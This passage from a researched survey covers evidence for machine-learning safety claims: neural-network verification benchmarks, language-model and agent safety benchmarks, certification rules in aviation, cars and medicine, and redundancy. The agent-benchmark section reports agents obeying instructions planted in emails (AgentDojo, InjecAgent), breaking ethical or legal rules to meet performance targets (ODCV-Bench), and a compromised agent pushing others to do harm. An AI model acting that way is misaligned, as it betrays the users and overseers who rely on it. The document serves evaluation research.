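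The best transformer result of 2026 is open to a similar doubt. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, 77 more than the winner. Because the designers had removed images with known counterexamples, other tools had little chance of exposing a false proof. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, including three on ACAS Xu. Its 200 proofs may be correct, but they need independent checking.

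Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require verification tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. A certifier would have good reason to ask for the same, since otherwise someone has to justify trusting the verifier as part of the safety case.

### Two cases from Collins Aerospace

Two of the benchmarks come from Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment. In one, CNNs estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from sensor readings taken in flight, so that an airline can replace it in time. Collins offered this benchmark to give verification researchers a realistic case from avionics, where manufacturers will need approval from certification authorities.

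The three networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and contain only convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLU. Some properties require robustness to changes of 5 to 40 per cent in 2 to 16 of the inputs. Others require the estimate to move in the right direction when the readings shift, or stay within an expected range whenever the inputs are within given ranges. Six tools solved all 62 cases in 2025, and seven did in 2026.

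This is encouraging for a product claim, because the manufacturer can choose an architecture that its verification tool supports. But all three networks are small and learned from the same dataset, so the result doesn't show that verification would work for an aircraft's cameras.

The second Collins benchmark is much larger, with 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million input values, but it has only six cases. The tools that solved it found a counterexample every time. These results show that verifiers can find faults in a network with inputs of that size, but not whether they could prove one safe.

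### What a proof about pixels leaves open

A proof of local robustness covers the neighbourhood of one image, so the share of images on which researchers can prove a network robust depends on the test set, as ordinary accuracy does.

The neighbourhood also leaves out most of what changes on the road. If a camera moves slightly and the edge of a black-and-white sign shifts by one pixel, the pixels along the edge can change by as much as 1, more than 80 times the ε of 0.012 in the study by König and colleagues. Fog and low sun change nearly the whole image. A larger ε doesn't solve this, because at ε = 0.5 an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no network that recognises more than one class could be robust on all of them.

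The networks in the traffic-sign benchmark were trained on German signs and also tested on Belgian and Chinese signs from the categories that the datasets share. One network's accuracy fell from 96.5 per cent on the German signs to 88.2 per cent on the Belgian and 81.5 per cent on the Chinese. Even a complete set of robustness proofs for the German test images would not have revealed this loss.

ACAS Xu is different because its inputs are physical quantities. A property can cover every combination of distance, angle and speed within stated ranges, so a proof applies directly to part of the operational design domain. The proof still assumes that the sensors measure these quantities correctly, and it covers a single advisory, not the whole encounter in which both aircraft respond.

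Some benchmarks try to describe operating conditions for cameras in a similar way. One calculates how an indoor scene would look after small camera movements, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 cases in both years. But these movements are only about a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. Other benchmarks add a second network that generates images from a few numbers, such as the distance to a vehicle ahead, and feeds them to the network under test. The verifier can then cover a whole range of distances with only five inputs. The proof applies only to the generated images, so a developer who wants to use it for a car must show separately that the generator can produce every image the car's camera might record.

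## Is safety research on language models as narrow?

Safety researchers also study large language models, which generate text. A typical benchmark for these models is a list of prompts with a rule for judging the answers. It might measure how often a model helps with a dangerous request, repeats a stereotype or presents a common myth as fact. Language-model researchers have a great many benchmarks but seldom use the same ones. The same is true of researchers who study attacks on tabular models, but not of those who study images.

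### Many benchmarks, few in common use

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026. It classes only seven as popular, meaning that researchers treat them as standards or cite them heavily. English is the only language in 165 of the 195, so most provide no evidence about a model's safety in other languages.

The code repositories of 137 benchmarks were stale, as were the copies of 96 benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models. A public list of prompts is less durable than an image dataset, which can go untouched for years and remain the same test. Developers may collect the prompts from the web with their other training data, and later models can then do well simply because they have seen the questions.

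Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks. Only one regularly updated a benchmark after publishing it. The others had no plans to, mostly because they had little incentive or because updating cost too much. The developers often didn't know whether anyone used their work. Those in industry evaluated deployed systems with their own tests, user logs and feedback rather than published benchmarks. With only five interviewees, recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts and social media, the study can't show how common any of this is.

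A review of published results does suggest that companies make little use of public benchmarks. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, found 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, 113 of them only in English. They then examined the 29 model releases behind the top 50 entries on a popular leaderboard in July 2024. Developers reported safety results for 16 of these releases. Across all 29, they had used only 14 of the open datasets, six of them just once. The most common was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats widespread misconceptions, with eight uses. (Some of the 144 datasets came out after these models, so the developers had somewhat fewer to choose from.)

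Developers tested 11 of the 16 releases on undisclosed private data, and for three they reported results only on such data. These tests may well be better than a public benchmark for checking a product claim, but outsiders can't verify them.

Independent evaluators don't share many datasets either. Röttger and colleagues found 26 open safety datasets in nine popular benchmark suites, and 17 of them appeared in only one suite. New datasets also overlap with old ones, so the 144 datasets amount to fewer than 144 independent tests. Of the 59 datasets published in 2024, 34 took some or all of their content from earlier datasets, compared with 10 of 43 the year before.

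### What the scores leave out

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and identified three main limitations, the first of which is coverage. In 170 of the benchmarks, researchers test only for risks they already know about, using triggers they chose in advance. Just five deal with problems, such as distribution shift, that are familiar from other machine-learning research but rarely included in safety tests.

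The second limitation is that 166 benchmarks reduce safety to a pass or a fail. Only 36 distinguish between more and less serious harm, and only 14 come with a principled reason for their scale. The third is that researchers measure a substitute for harm, such as how often a model refuses a request, and treat it as harm itself. Halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the damage that toxic text does.

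To bring a refusal rate closer to actual risk, Yu and colleagues propose the calculation

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Weighting by real use applies the same idea as the earlier formula for generalisation error. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic, refused 97.8 per cent of benchmark requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of those involving hate or toxicity. In a collection of real conversations, such requests made up about 5 and 14 in every 10,000, respectively. Multiplying these shares by the proportion of benchmark requests the model did not refuse gives calibrated frequencies of about 11 and 69 per million requests. The second frequency is about six times the first, although the refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points. The calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as benchmark prompts, which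 may not be true.

Scores with the same name can also measure different things. Solanke found that a "safety score" may measure either whether a model withholds forbidden information or how safe its medical answers are. A high refusal rate is good if the requests are harmful but bad if they are harmless. The catalogue does not record how often such differences occur.

As the rule of three implies, even a perfect score is weak evidence when the harm is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that produces no harmful output on a benchmark of 520 prompts. If the model's true rate of harmful output is either 1 or 0.5 per cent, this result cuts the odds of the higher rate to about a fourteenth of their previous value. If the true rate is either 0.1 or 0.05 per cent, the odds of the higher rate fall by only about a quarter.

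### Do agent benchmarks agree?

A language model becomes an agent when developers let it act, for example by sending emails or running code. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examines 40 benchmarks for such systems. In 34 of them, the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Twenty-four measure only safety, and an agent that refused to do anything would get a perfect score on many of those.

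They also compared 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm measures how often an agent carries out a harmful request. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure how often it obeys instructions that an outsider has planted in material it reads, such as an email. ODCV-Bench measures how often it breaks ethical or legal rules to meet a performance target. The study used 50 cases per model on AgentHarm and InjecAgent, about 250 on AgentDojo and about 80 on ODCV-Bench. The table shows the share of unsafe results for six of the models.

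| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Grok was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. To measure agreement across all four benchmarks, Li, Fung and colleagues used Kendall's W, which without ties is

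W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of benchmarks and n is the number of models. S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank total across the benchmarks and the average rank total. W is 1 if every benchmark puts the models in the same order. Random orders give an average W of 1/m, which is 0.25 for four benchmarks. The study's reported W for the 11 models with complete results is 0.10 (p = 0.94), which shows no sign of agreement among the benchmarks.

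This evidence is weaker than it looks. Ten of the 12 models scored zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark hardly ranks them. GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini obeyed planted instructions every time on AgentDojo but never on InjecAgent, which is puzzling because both benchmarks test the same risk. The study's explanation is that very capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones, but this does not account for the zeros on InjecAgent.

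A mix-up between successful and failed attacks in the AgentDojo scores could produce such a pattern. W is about 0.2 when calculated from the published scores with the usual correction for ties, but about 0.56 if the AgentDojo column is reversed, a level of agreement that chance would rarely produce. Someone should check these scores before anyone concludes that the rankings are unrelated.

Some disagreements between benchmarks don't depend on AgentDojo. Claude and Gemini had the same score on AgentHarm, but Gemini broke the rules on ODCV-Bench almost four times as often as Claude did. Llama was by far the worst model on InjecAgent but had the second-lowest rate of violations on ODCV-Bench. A model can resist planted instructions and still cheat to meet a target, so these differences need not mean that either benchmark is faulty. Developers should therefore choose a benchmark for the risk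 their product faces, and a claim that one model is "safer" should name the risk.

### Which models do researchers test?

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) counts the model families used in 274 papers on agents and security. It describes OpenAI's GPT models as nearly universal. Meta's Llama models appear in 137 papers, Anthropic's Claude models in 120 and Mistral's in 48. Researchers tested only GPT models in 47 papers, about one in six. The survey includes papers that use agents to attack or defend computer systems, so the shares may differ for research on the safety of the agents themselves.

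Some recent evaluations are much broader. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) covers 22 models from many companies, and *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, tests several generations of the same model families to see whether newer models are safer. However, *ForesightSafety Bench* relies mainly on one model, GPT-4o, to grade the answers, so a bias in GPT-4o could affect the results for all 22.

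An experiment on mathematics shows how misleading results from a single model family can be. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning in which a model is rewarded for each correct answer to a maths problem. They then gave every answer a 50 per cent chance of a reward, whether or not it was right. These random rewards raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when only correct answers were rewarded.

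The same random rewards made Llama3.1-8B-Instruct 6.4 points worse. OLMo2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with correct rewards. Shao and colleagues also tried two recently published training methods on several model families. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on others. Researchers who tested a new reward only on Qwen could credit it with a gain that random rewards would nearly have matched.

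Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math often writes its reasoning as computer code, even though it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time with code and 28.0 per cent without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code from 65 to over 90 per cent. In the revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this increase to a limit on the size of each training update, which can strengthen habits the model already has.

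But more code can't be the whole explanation. If answers with code and answers without it had each stayed as accurate as before, using code in every answer would have raised overall accuracy by only 11.5 points, from 49.4 to 60.9 per cent. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a continuing dispute in which some researchers suspect that Qwen had already seen the test problems. On a 2025 competition whose problems are newer than the models, the incorrect and other imperfect rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points, which fits that suspicion.

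These findings are a reason to test safety training on several model families, though they are not themselves about safety. A training method may depend on a tendency that only one family has.

Where researchers have tested safety findings on several models, the general result has often held, but the numbers have varied widely. Li, Fung and colleagues report that none of 16 agents had a safety score above 60 per cent on Agent-SafetyBench. They also describe a benchmark in which one compromised agent tries to make others do harm. All eight language models tested were vulnerable, but the success rate ranged from 3 to 53 per cent. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which covers 12 models, reports that newer versions were safer in some families, but by varying amounts.

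*SecureGARD* (2026) describes a defence that checks an agent's actions against explicit rules while the agent works. No attack in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded with any of the five language models tested. This suggests that the protection does not depend on the model's ability to recognise an attack, although the comparison used only one benchmark. When there was no attack, the agent completed between 23.4 and 61.4 per cent of ordinary tasks, depending on the model.

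### Studies of outdated models

Researchers can still test the same ResNet-50 that others tested years ago, but companies replace language models every few months and often withdraw the old ones. A language model study may therefore be out of date when it is published. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 records, includes one study whose newest model was about 21 days old at publication and another whose model family was about 639 days old.

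The best measurements come from medicine. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) covers 11,628 records on language models in healthcare. It measures how long after the release of the newest model family it names each record was published. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in mid-2026.

Some of this increase may be an artefact, because the study groups "ChatGPT" with GPT-3.5, and a paper that mentions only ChatGPT may have used a newer model. The delay also grew, but more slowly, among papers on model families that still had new versions coming out in 2024 or later.

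Over the same period, the research became much less concentrated on one model family, although the evidence became older. The most popular family's share of mentions fell from 72.0 to 25.3 per cent, and the number of families named in a quarter rose from 5 to 37.

The problem was worst in randomised trials, usually the strongest evidence in medicine. Of the trials that named a model, 62.1 per cent tested a discontinued family, compared with 15.6 per cent of preprints. Only half specified the version tested, so a hospital often can't tell whether a trial's result applies to the model it is considering buying.

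## What do certification rules ask of datasets and models?

Hospitals and airlines can rarely test a model thoroughly themselves, so they depend on regulators and standards bodies to decide what evidence the manufacturer must produce. These bodies wrote many of their rules for software that people had programmed line by line.

### Why older standards fit learned behaviour badly

DO-178C covers software in aircraft, and ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Under DO-178C, developers break each requirement down into more detailed ones and trace these to the source code. An auditor can then find the code that implements a given requirement, or the requirement that a given line implements.

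This doesn't work for a neural network, because training produces the weights and nobody can point to the ones that implement a requirement such as "detect an aircraft on the runway". *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, lists this missing link between requirements and weights among the reasons aviation needs a new standard.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty of certifying machine learning to DO-178C's assumption that software is deterministic. That assumption is only part of the problem, since a trained network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input. Writing the requirement is harder, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Developers supply examples instead, so the dataset in effect becomes part of the specification. If it contains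 no pedestrians with umbrellas, the specification has a gap that an auditor won't find by reading the requirements.

Code coverage also loses most of its value for neural networks, because the program that runs a network consists largely of loops that multiply and add, and a handful of images will run nearly every line of it. Neuron coverage was meant as a substitute, but it performed poorly, as described earlier.

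ISO 26262 is also limited to hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. A network that misses a pedestrian because its training data contained few people at dusk hasn't malfunctioned in this sense, since every part of the car is working as designed.

### Aviation: EASA's concept paper

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published the most detailed guidance in aviation, though it is not legally binding. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning (March 2024) sets objectives for applicants (companies seeking approval) and suggests ways to meet them.

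Applicants first define the operational design domain as a list of parameters with ranges. The parameters can include sensor properties, such as a camera's contrast or the blur from vibration. Applicants then have to show that their data are complete, meaning they cover the whole domain, and representative, meaning they follow the right distribution.

To check a dataset's completeness, EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes and counting the data points in each. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with ten ranges each give 10¹⁰ boxes, so even a billion images would leave at least nine-tenths of them empty. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026) addresses this problem.

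EASA expects applicants to cover all pairs of parameters when they measure the model's performance. If that means every pair of ranges, the same ten parameters give only 45 × 100 = 4,500 combinations, which is feasible. But a test set can include fog at dusk, fog on a wet runway and a wet runway at dusk without including all three together.

Representativeness has a similar problem. For simple quantities such as altitude or time of day, applicants can use standard statistical tests to compare the data with the expected distribution. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes testing one parameter at a time, before a separate check of completeness. If a tenth of flights take place in fog and a tenth at night, a dataset can match both figures and still contain no flights in fog at night. EASA also warns that such parameters may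 not describe images in enough detail, because nobody can list every possible background.

The test data must be separate from the data used to train and tune the model, and in safety-related applications the sets must not share any data points. EASA says test data should ideally come from the real world, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example for conditions beyond normal flight. As an exception, a network that imitates an existing high-fidelity model can be tested entirely on data from that model. If poor test results lead a developer to change the training, the old test set may no longer count as independent, and the developer may need a new one. EASA's guidance comes closest to a rule on dataset diversity where it lists collecting data from a single source as a possible cause of error and bias.

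Applicants can choose any architecture, but they have to document their choice of model family, learning algorithm and activation functions. They may choose a simpler model over the most accurate one if the simpler model performs well enough. They also have to analyse how much the training result depends on factors such as the random starting weights, which addresses the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found.

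### How much worse could the model do in operation?

EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, which is a limit on the gap between a model's error in development and its error in operation. One classic bound depends on the VC dimension d, a measure of how complex the model family is. With probability of at least 1 − δ, the gap is less than

√( (d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N )

where N is the number of training examples. Take d = 1 million, which is modest for an image network, N = 10 million and δ = 0.05. The bound is about 55 percentage points, which is useless. Reducing it to one point would take roughly 124 billion examples.

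EASA accepts that these bounds are often too loose for neural networks, and notes that applicants can get bounds from a large test set instead. With 10,000 independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error rate within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured one with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the architecture. Both kinds of bound assume that the data come from the same distribution as the inputs in operation.

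The guidance doesn't require a specific error rate, sample size or number of datasets. Applicants define and document the acceptable levels, which depend on the use. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) adds that EASA doesn't specify which tools and processes to use. This flexibility is reasonable, since a maintenance aid and a landing system need very different error rates, but it leaves a lot for the applicant and the authority to negotiate.

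A company that wants to use an approved system at a new airport has to collect and check data for the new conditions and test the model again, although EASA expects no change to the description of the architecture. Similarly, a company that wants to reuse a pretrained model has to assess whether the model's original operating conditions match the new ones. If the company also fine-tunes the model for a new task, nearly all the objectives on data and learning apply again.

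### What happened when researchers tried the methods

EASA commissioned a two-year project called MLEAP to find practical ways of meeting these objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP Final Report* (May 2024), describe three test cases with different performance targets:

| Task | Target |
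|---|---|
| Transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, with several accents and background noise | 10 per cent of words wrong |
| Finding lightning damage and dents in photographs of aircraft | 95 per cent accuracy |
| Replacing the ACAS Xu lookup tables | A complete fit to the tables |

These are targets for three research cases, not thresholds for approval. They do show why a single figure would make little sense across aviation.

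The project identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative. The researchers tried methods on small toy datasets first, then larger datasets for similar tasks, and finally the aviation cases. None of the methods could isolate any of the factors, and none was good enough to use alone. Methods that helped with tables or images didn't always suit other data, and the experiments on speech gave no useful results for completeness and representativeness. Galibert and colleagues still found most of the methods worth using, but experts have to interpret the results, so an applicant can't rely on a program alone to certify that a dataset is complete.

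They also warn that some measures meant to indicate good generalisation are negatively correlated with it. A developer who relied on such a measure could choose the worse model.

### Where the aviation rules stand

EASA is turning its guidance into regulation. In November 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA explains in *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article from Halldale, that organisations will have to define an operational domain and ensure that their training, validation and test data represent it accurately. The data sets must be independent of each other, and a certified system may not keep learning in service. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the separate branches of aviation.

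EASA (2026) has also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present. Comments are open until 12 August. EASA (2026) has suggested questions for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific to ask applicants, including how they selected their datasets and whether their validation covers abnormal conditions.

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, known as ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. In a 2025 presentation, they gave June 2026 as the target for publication, after a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

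The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled data before release and don't change afterwards. It also excludes software above development assurance level C. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Failures that could be expected to kill people belong to levels A and B, so the draft excludes the most dangerous uses. Under the draft, developers derive performance and data requirements from the needs of the particular aircraft system.

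### Road vehicles

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards outside ISO 26262 that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. It also covers foreseeable misuse. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They then aim to reduce both the known and unknown hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level, by fixing the known ones and searching for unknown ones.

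The data has to cover the known conditions, and the developer also has to look for conditions that nobody thought to list, for example by driving on public roads or generating random scenarios in simulation. A random sample of ordinary driving can contain hardly any of these unlisted conditions, even if it is independent of the training data.

Developers set their own acceptance criteria and work out how much validation they need. The standard doesn't fix a universal rate or prescribe a type of model.

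ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It treats a dataset much like a safety-related component, with its own requirements, design, verification and maintenance. Developers have to consider how gaps or errors in the data could lead to dangerous behaviour, use separate data for training and testing, and justify their choice of AI technology for the task. As with ISO 21448, the thresholds come from each vehicle's safety requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 is not a law but a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue more quickly than a full standard.

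### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers devices from design to monitoring after sale. It recommends that manufacturers' applications describe where the training and test data came from, show that the data reflect the intended patients and conditions of use, and report performance both overall and for relevant groups of patients. It sets no general minimum for accuracy or sample size.

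In 2021, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published ten principles of good machine-learning practice, which cover the independence of training and test data. Under these principles, manufacturers should consider patients, equipment and sites as possible sources of dependence between the two datasets. This is stricter than forbidding shared images. If one X-ray of a patient is in the training data and another is in the test data, the test is too easy. If all the data come from one hospital, the test can't detect the drop in accuracy that models often show at other hospitals.

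The principles also call for a model design that suits the available data and reduces known risks such as overfitting, where a model learns accidental details of its training examples. They don't favour any architecture, but a manufacturer with 2,000 scans might have good reason to use a smaller network than one with two million scans.

### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a general legal standard for datasets. Training, validation and test data for high-risk systems must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The data must also reflect the geographical, behavioural and functional setting in which the system will operate. Providers must document where the data came from, check for bias and identify gaps.

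The EU AI Act defines testing data as data used to independently evaluate a system before it goes on the market. Providers can meet the quality criteria with a combination of datasets, so a company could combine scans from several hospitals even if no single hospital's scans are representative. The Act doesn't require a particular number of datasets, and whether three hospitals are enough depends on the system's intended purpose. Article 10 regulates the data and leaves the choice of architecture open. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness but doesn't set a numerical threshold.

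Article 10 doesn't apply directly to most AI in cars and aircraft. Instead, the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts new rules under the existing laws for those sectors. That is why EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as a response to the Act. Waller's slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* link EASA's objective on unfair bias to the part of Article 10 on biases that could affect health and safety. By contrast, the Act as passed applied its high-risk requirements directly to medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale.

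The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its obligations apply in stages. As passed, its obligations were to start on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Manufacturers can find the dates that apply to their products in the consolidated text of the Act.

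### A complete safety case: SMIRK

Few companies publish their safety cases. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published one for a research system, together with its software. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When its radar detects an object on a collision course, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and the car brakes only if it does.

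Borg and colleagues deliberately limited the operating conditions to one pedestrian on a simple rural road in daylight and clear weather. They followed AMLAS, a procedure from the University of York for building safety cases for machine-learning components. It requires them to argue that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For instance, the images must show a road from a vehicle's point of view and include pedestrians at the distances and positions that the operating conditions allow.

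The pedestrian detector has to meet three numerical requirements. It may miss at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres, and it may raise false alarms in at most 0.1 per cent of images. In 99 per cent of five-image sequences, it may miss the pedestrian no more than once. The requirement on sequences is probably the strictest. If a detector missed the pedestrian in 7 per cent of images and its misses were independent, it would miss at least two out of five in about 4 per cent of sequences, four times the limit. To meet the limit, it would have to miss the pedestrian in no more than about 3.3 per cent of images. Real misses tend to cluster because consecutive images are similar, so the developer has to test whole sequences.

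SMIRK uses a single detector architecture, a CNN called YOLOv5, which is enough for a claim about one product. The data are a more serious limitation, because all the training and test images came from the same simulator, with a small set of computer-generated people. Keeping the test images separate prevents the network from scoring well by memorising them, but it doesn't show how the network would respond to a real camera, real clothing or a person whose shape the simulator can't produce.

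The check for unfamiliar images has the same limitation. Borg and colleagues tested it on simple geometric objects such as cubes and cones, which are very different from most of what a car would meet on a road. When the check rejects an image as unfamiliar, SMIRK doesn't brake. This avoids dangerous, needless braking but leaves the driver to respond to a pedestrian who looks unusual.

The safety case therefore supports a claim about SMIRK in its simulated conditions. It also shows that a team can follow AMLAS and ISO 21448 from start to finish for a machine-learning component. To extend the claim to a real road, even a straight one in good weather, the team would need test data recorded on that road with the car's own camera. One completed case is also weak evidence that the procedure would catch the faults in other systems.

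### How a regulator could use a paper tested on MNIST

Suppose a company wants approval for a network that reads airport signs, and plans to make it more robust with the retraining method that Xu and colleagues tested only on MNIST. Under EASA's guidance, the company has to document and justify its choice of learning algorithm. A regulator could accept their paper as a reason to try the method, because it shows that the method has worked at least once, with little loss of ordinary accuracy.

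The company can't use the paper to meet the objectives on performance and robustness, which require tests of its own model across its operational design domain. A regulator could ask the company to train the same network with and without the method, using several random seeds, and to compare the resulting models on separate images of airport signs. Once the company has these results, the MNIST figures hardly matter, because success on adversarial digits wouldn't make up for failure on the signs.

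MLEAP used toy datasets in much the same way, to learn how the tools worked and check that the researchers had implemented them correctly. Some failures on small problems also deserve more weight than successes. For instance, the verifier ACT gave wrong answers on ACAS Xu, which is a reason not to trust its proofs about larger networks until someone has explained the errors.

### Can several different models make up for narrow evidence?

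A company might fit two or three different models in the same system to avoid depending on one. Article 15 of the AI Act mentions technical redundancy as a way to achieve robustness. For example, if two pedestrian detectors each miss 1 per cent of pedestrians and their errors are independent, only 1 pedestrian in 10,000 will be missed by both.

If each misses a share p and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss is

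p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.3, the combined failure rate is about 31 in 10,000. The second detector still helps, since one detector alone would fail 100 times in 10,000, but the system fails about 31 times as often as it would if the failures were independent.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption on ordinary software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification, for a simplified anti-missile system, and the researchers ran all of them on a million random inputs. The programs were quite reliable, failing on average on about 7 in 10,000 inputs. If programs with the measured failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often.

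Although the programmers hadn't copied from each other, they made mistakes on the same inputs because some inputs were harder than others. Neural networks can fail together for the same reason. Suppose two detectors each miss 9.1 per cent of pedestrians in fog and 0.1 per cent otherwise, and a tenth of pedestrians appear in fog. Each misses 1 per cent overall. Even if their errors are independent within each kind of weather, both miss about 8 pedestrians in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 if their errors were independent overall. If neither detector had any fog in its training data, using a different architecture for one of them probably wouldn't help much.

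In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make more similar errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed, so a developer who picks the two best models may get less independent errors than one who picks two weaker models.

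This study concerns text, so its figures don't carry over to pedestrian detectors. But the conditions that make shared errors likely, such as training data from the same sources, also apply to vision models. Pinto and colleagues found that modern CNNs and transformers both relied too much on textures and backgrounds. Using different sensors probably gives more protection than using different networks on the same camera, because fog that hides a person from a camera has much less effect on radar.

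The way a system combines its models also affects which errors it makes. If a car brakes when either detector reports a pedestrian, it will miss fewer people but brake more often when no one is there. If it brakes only when both agree, as with the two checks in SMIRK, false alarms fall, but a mistake by either one can stop the car from braking.

If two components failed independently, a developer would need far less testing. The developer could show with about 3,000 failure-free trials that each component fails at most once in 1,000 times, then multiply the rates to claim at most one joint failure in a million. Without independence, the developer has to test the components together in their real operating conditions, which takes about three million trials by the rule of three.

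## What stands in the way of broader evaluation, and what would improve it?

Regulators expect manufacturers to collect evidence about their own products, but no comparable rule requires researchers who publish a general method to test it on varied data. Most of these researchers have good practical reasons to use the familiar datasets.

### Why researchers keep using the same data

Experiments on small images need less computation. A 1,024 × 1,024 image has as many pixels as 1,024 CIFAR-10 images. New data are expensive to collect. Bernard Koch estimates in the AIhub interview *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022) that a really good dataset can cost millions of dollars. Few institutions have enough data to make one for a subject like self-driving cars.

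Koch, who led the study that measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, also suggests a social cause. Researchers may know of a more suitable dataset but use a famous one because their paper would otherwise lack legitimacy. This is an informed opinion, since Koch's study measured concentration and not its causes, but it fits what Dehghani and colleagues reported about reviewers.

Companies hold much of the most relevant data and rarely share it. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people who worked on automated driving, each at a different organisation. None used outside data on crashes or near-crashes in their design work. Public datasets mattered little to most of them, except for comparing algorithms or gaining visibility.

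All twelve saw benefits in sharing. One described how companies in the San Francisco Bay Area send cars down the same streets to record the same things. The twelve considered privacy manageable, since most already blur faces. They worried most about what the data would reveal to competitors, such as the design of unreleased sensors or the situations in which a model fails. One team had learned to find serious collisions with cyclists by searching for a person lying on the ground, and sharing the selected recordings could reveal this method. Crash data can also raise awkward questions about legal liability.

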